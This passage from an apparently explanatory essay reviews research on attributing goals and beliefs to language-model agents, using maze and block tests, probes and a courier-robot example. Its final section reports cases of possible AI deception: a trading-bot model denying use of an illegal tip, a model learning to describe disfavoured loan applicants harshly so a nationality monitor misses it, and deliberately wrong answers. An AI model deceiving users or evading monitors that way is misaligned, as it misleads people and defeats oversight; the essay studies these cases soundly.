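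The score also depends on the model making a proper effort in the separate tests. A model that measured carelessly everywhere would score 1, because the tester would mistake its carelessness for the limit of its ability. This error raises scores, so it doesn't threaten the finding that most models fell short. It would be more worrying if a model could do each part of a task but couldn't see how the parts fit together, because its low score would then reflect poor planning. Everitt and colleagues read the models' written reasoning and found that they nearly always had the right approach, although in three of the four tasks some models needed a hint that their first idea for the towers might not be the best one.

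The models came out in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the models and not just about one task. The order was also similar on two tests of persistence. In one, a tower collapsed at a certain height and the agent could rebuild it or give up. The other counted how many times the agent measured a single block before reporting its height. But some weaker models got stuck in a loop on the second test, so repeated measuring may not be evidence that an agent wants an accurate height. A tester could check by removing the random error from the measurements. An agent that knew about the change and wanted an accurate height would stop after one measurement.

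All of these tasks involve blocks. Everitt and colleagues think that showing that goal-directedness is a general trait would ideally take hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains.

### A key with no door

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for goals in the behaviour and internal workings of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model whose weights OpenAI has published. The model sees a maze drawn in text characters and moves one square at a time towards a goal square.

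Arghal and colleagues let a language model see the whole maze, so missing information can't explain its mistakes. They had first tried hiding most of the squares, but the model retraced its steps, ran into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1 Thinking, a far more capable model, also retraced its steps and headed for known dead ends. Both models reasoned about their next move but seldom about earlier ones. Failures like these make it hard to tell whether an agent lacks a goal or only the ability to reach it.

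With the whole maze visible, 97.3% of the model's moves were optimal in 7 × 7 mazes and 78.7% in 15 × 15 mazes. Walls mattered even more than size, as all of its moves were optimal when there were no inner walls, but only 66.6% were in mazes with no circular paths. A limited planner that wanted to reach the goal would show this pattern, but so would an agent that habitually moved in the goal's direction, because that works in an open space and fails in a maze.

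Arghal and colleagues then changed the mazes without making them harder, by reflecting them, rotating them, exchanging rows and columns, and swapping the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference. Reflecting the mazes would have exposed a habit of turning right if the goal had usually been to the right. But if goals lay equally often in all directions, that habit would have helped as often as it hurt, and the averages might not have changed. A habit of heading towards the goal would work equally well after all four changes.

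The most informative tests used a key. The model's instructions explained that keys open doors, and Arghal and colleagues varied whether the key was any use:

| Maze | Picked up the key | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the way | 100% | 100% |
| There is a key but no door | 17% | 98.9% |
| Two equally short routes, with a useless key on one | 67.3% | 71.4% |
| The same two routes without a key | – | 75.5% |

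The first row alone is weak evidence of a goal, because a model that always collected keys would do equally well. The drop from 100% to 17% is much stronger evidence. The model mostly took the key when it needed it and left it otherwise, which is the kind of adjustment Kenton and colleagues look for.

The remaining 17% looks more like a habit. Of the model's wrong moves in the maze without a door, 75% took it towards the key. On an open grid, every step brings an agent either closer to a given square or further away, so chance alone would give roughly half. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress from material about games, and that its instructions didn't fully override this. The third row fits their explanation, since a model with no preference would take each route about half the time. But a slight preference for the route with the key isn't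 irrational, since both routes are equally short. With only about a hundred attempts, the four-point drop in success could easily be due to chance.

An interpreter could still rationalise the detours by supposing that the model thinks a door might appear later, or that it wants the key for its own sake. Browning and Theunissen (2026), in *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, compare such puzzles with those social scientists face when studying strange behaviour in other cultures. They recommend pragmatic approaches that allow for several kinds of explanation, and argue that these help us see when behaviour is irrational and better explained in non-rational terms.

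The rival explanations for the detours to the key predict different behavior. If the model associates keys with progress, it should detour less often when the instructions call the same object a pebble. If it wants to collect the object, the name shouldn't matter much, but it should detour less often as the detour gets longer. If neither change makes a difference, it would be reasonable to stop looking for the model's reasons and look for a fault in how it reads the maze.

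### Maps and plans inside the model

A wrong move can be sensible if the agent is mistaken about the maze's layout. Arghal and colleagues used probes to find out how GPT-OSS-20B represented the maze. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Here the probe predicted whether each square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing.

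The activations contain at least an approximate map of the maze. The best probe classified roughly 70% of squares correctly. It nearly always labelled the true goal square as the goal, but it often gave neighbouring squares the same label. When limited to one goal square, its prediction was on average less than two steps from the true one, even in the largest mazes. It was much less reliable at identifying walls.

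Arghal and colleagues next worked out the best moves on these decoded maps. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map, compared with about 87% in the real maze, so the decoded map fits the model's behaviour slightly worse than the real maze does. However, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues infer that many errors come from a poor map and not from a lack of goal-directedness. They may be right, but some moves would look right on almost any map. If the goal lies diagonally across an open space, for example, two of the four possible moves are optimal. Comparing the model's errors with maps decoded from other mazes would show how much of the 57.9% is due to chance.

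They also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations. The decoder got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model had written out its reasoning, and 66.5% of the time afterwards. Its longer predictions were better before the reasoning, when it got the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would get all five right about 0.1% of the time. That is a weak baseline, though, because moves in a maze tend to repeat, and guessing the same direction five times would probably beat it too.

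Finding information in a network doesn't show that the network uses it. Arghal and colleagues therefore replaced some activations with ones from a maze in which the agent or the goal was in a different place. This changed the model's choices only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, either at the text describing the maze or just before the answer. Changing a single layer where the probes had found the map had no effect. They consider the causal link between the map and the model's behaviour an open question.

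Even a causal link would not by itself show that the model was trying to reach the goal square. A probe that locates the square has found something like a belief about where it is, and a model instructed to avoid the square would need the same information. The evidence that this model was trying to reach the square comes from its moves.

### Logging what an agent believes and wants

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a much more ambitious use of internal evidence, which he calls thought logging. A separate system would take the facts about an AI system's computation, and perhaps its surroundings, and produce a running list of its propositional attitudes. For the courier robot, part of the log might look like this:

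- Goal: Ana has the parcel.
- Judgement (probability 0.8): Ana is in 214.
- Goal: I open the door of 214.
- Action: I open the door of 214.

A complete log may be impossible. If the robot believes that Ana is in 214, it arguably also believes that either Ana is in 214 or the moon is made of cheese, along with endless similar propositions. Chalmers suggests recording only the attitudes that are active at a given moment, or the most important ones. He would also like the log to show which attitudes led to which others, and the mechanisms behind them. He doesn't require the system to have a mind. Even a thermostat has something like a goal in his broad sense, and he thinks such states are enough to help us predict and explain what a system does.

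Chalmers reviews four existing methods, and none of them comes close to a full log. In the best-known example of causal tracing, researchers found activations in the language model GPT-J that were important for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They edited the model to say "Rome", and it also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But it didn't name the Eiffel Tower when asked to complete a sentence about a tower in Rome. Davidson would ask whether a state that lacks this connection is really the belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome.

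Probes can decode whole propositions, but a researcher has to choose the propositions in advance and usually needs to know which are true to train the probe. It isn't obvious how she could train one for goals, since she has no independent record of which goals the system has.

Sparse autoencoders don't require researchers to choose concepts in advance. These networks describe a model's activations as a short list of active features, drawn from millions of possible ones. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model talked about the bridge obsessively. But a list of active concepts doesn't show how the model relates them to each other. If the features for "parcel" and "wet floor" are both active in the courier robot, it could be planning to put the parcel on the wet floor or taking care not to.

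A model's written reasoning is already in sentences and sometimes mentions goals, but it often misreports why the model gave an answer and leaves a lot out. In one case, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure the blocks again and then didn't. A log based on what it wrote would include an aim that its actions didn't support.

Better tools could reduce these problems, though they wouldn't remove the indeterminacy of interpretation.

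### Why internal evidence needs behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that researchers can't identify beliefs or goals by looking inside a model unless they also study how it behaves in many settings. Researchers typically find an internal state and check it against a list of features. For example, a belief should usually be true, fit with other beliefs, occur across different subjects and guide behaviour. Friedman and Duede object that quite different states can pass the same checks.

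A probe that seems to detect what a model takes to be true may instead be detecting what experts widely believe, because the two match for most sentences in the training data. Some early probes for truth failed on sentences containing "not". Later studies have had more success, but researchers still disagree about whether language models have beliefs.

Their best example is the difference between believing something and accepting it for practical purposes. Suppose the courier robot thinks the lift is very probably working but acts as if it were broken when carrying something fragile. It accepts that the lift is broken without believing it, yet this internal state might influence its route in much the same way as a belief would. An observer can tell the difference by giving the robot a cheap, sturdy parcel. If the robot had only accepted that the lift was broken, it should now take the lift,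 because acceptance depends on what is at stake, whereas a belief should change only with the evidence.

Friedman and Duede also discuss experiments on how Claude writes rhyming couplets. The model appears to choose the last word of a line in advance, but an alternative rhyme still influences the line as it writes. Williams, who reviewed these experiments to ask whether language models have intentions, took this as a sign that the model isn't committed to its choice in the way people are committed to their intentions. Friedman and Duede reply that people often choose a plan that leaves a second one open. A courier who intends to take the lift may still prefer a lift next to the stairs. The two rhymes alone don't settle which description is better.

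One argument, borrowed from neuroscience, is that nobody would discover flight by studying a single feather. Biologists who study weakly electric fish, for example, had mapped how the fish respond to electrical signals that cover their whole bodies. Watching the fish hunt led them to test narrower signals, like those prey produce, and they found an internal filtering mechanism they had missed.

Friedman and Duede recommend varying a language model's training, standing instructions, prompts, available tools and earlier conversation, and recording what it does. They think researchers can answer many practical questions this way without deciding whether the model has mental states. This is good advice, and Arghal and colleagues' useless key is a small example of it. But researchers also need to interpret the behaviour. To test whether the robot merely accepts that the lift is broken, an observer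 must know what raises the stakes for it, which depends on what it wants.

### Whether models act stably enough to have goals

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein survey five conditions that philosophers have placed on internal representation, such as carrying information about the world and affecting what the system does, and argue that language models meet all of them. One of their examples is a model trained only on lists of Othello moves. Probes could read the state of each square on the board from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7%.

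They are much less sure that language models have beliefs and desires, because these also require stable dispositions to act. They ask whether a model's outputs are stable enough that we can best explain them as promoting goals, and find its behaviour in games suggestive but inconclusive.

Some researchers have looked for this stability in what models say they prefer. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had models choose between many pairs of outcomes and fitted utility functions to the answers. The larger models' choices were more coherent, with fewer circular preferences. But Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that models' answers to survey questions about cultural values varied a good deal with the format of the question. An agent whose preferences depend on a questionnaire's layout may have coherent preferences within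 each layout, but an observer couldn't use them to predict what it will do elsewhere. Even stable answers would only be evidence of what a model says it would choose, which may differ from what it does. If a courier robot said it wanted to save battery charge but then took the longest route, its statement would be weak evidence that it had that goal.

Chalmers thinks instability is a reason to attribute different judgements to a model at different times, not to deny that it has any. This allows an observer to describe a single conversation in terms of the model's beliefs and goals, but not to assume that they carry over to the next one.

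### When both the beliefs and the goals are unknown

Suppose the courier robot reports that Ana was out when she was at her desk. Several explanations fit:

| What the robot believed | What it was trying to do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ana was out | Report accurately | An honest mistake |
| Ana was in | Hide the fact that it skipped the delivery | Deceit |
| Ana was in | Play an unreliable courier, as it thought someone had asked | Role-play |
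| Nothing relevant | Nothing relevant | A reflex, such as sending this message whenever a door opens slowly |

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. Calling an agent deceptive therefore requires claims about what it believes and what it wants. If we know two of the three things involved, an agent's beliefs, desires and actions, we can often work out the third. We can guess what an animal believes from what it does because we know that it wants to eat, mate and stay alive. With a language model, we often know only what it does, so we can't infer its beliefs in the same way.

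In one test of deception, a model plays a trading bot that receives an illegal tip. If it trades on the tip, its manager asks whether it had inside information, and the model may deny it. The denial looks like a lie to avoid trouble, but the researchers have given the model a name, a job and a story, and it may take these as a request to play a character who lies. If so, it isn't trying to deceive anyone outside the story.

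Models seem to treat some tests as fiction. In a scenario about a secret agent who has to reassure the President, Gemini 2.5 Pro added stage directions about its posture and tone of voice. When the researchers showed it prompts from the same set of tests and asked who had probably written them, it very often named an AI safety researcher or an engineer. The question may have led the model to suspect a test, so its answers don't prove that it recognized the scenarios as fiction while responding to them.

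A model's beliefs can also change with the prompt. When the instructions told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from a different company, it kept saying so and was very hard to talk out of it. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this effect. The paper concludes that the first instruction probably changed what the model believed about itself. On that reading, "I am Qwen" was false but honest, and a researcher would be wrong to call it a lie just because the same model had called itself Gemini the day before.

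In another experiment, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications. They rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. It may have planned to hide its reasons, or training may only have given it a habit of writing harshly about some applicants. Similarly, a dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may have meant to deceive its owner, or may only have learned that whining gets the door opened.

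Limited ability makes it even harder to tell what goal a model has. In one test, models were told that a correct answer would help the user do serious harm, and that they should reply with a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so on purpose. A competent deceiver wouldn't confess, so Gemma may have been trying to refuse within the rules it had been given, or it may have been trying to deceive the user but been unable to keep quiet about it.

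According to the paper, a present model's written reasoning is good evidence of deception when it plainly states an intention to mislead someone, but a model may also deceive without writing anything down. Agents that use tools also provide evidence through their actions, which can contradict what they say. If the robot reports that Ana is out and then takes an urgent letter straight to her desk, it probably believed that she was in, which settles one of the two unknowns.

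To find out why the robot sends false reports, an engineer can vary what it would gain from them. She could tell it that missed deliveries no longer count against it, or that nobody will read its reports this week. If the false reports stop, the robot was probably sending them for their effect on the reader. If they continue at the same rate, she should check the code that writes them.
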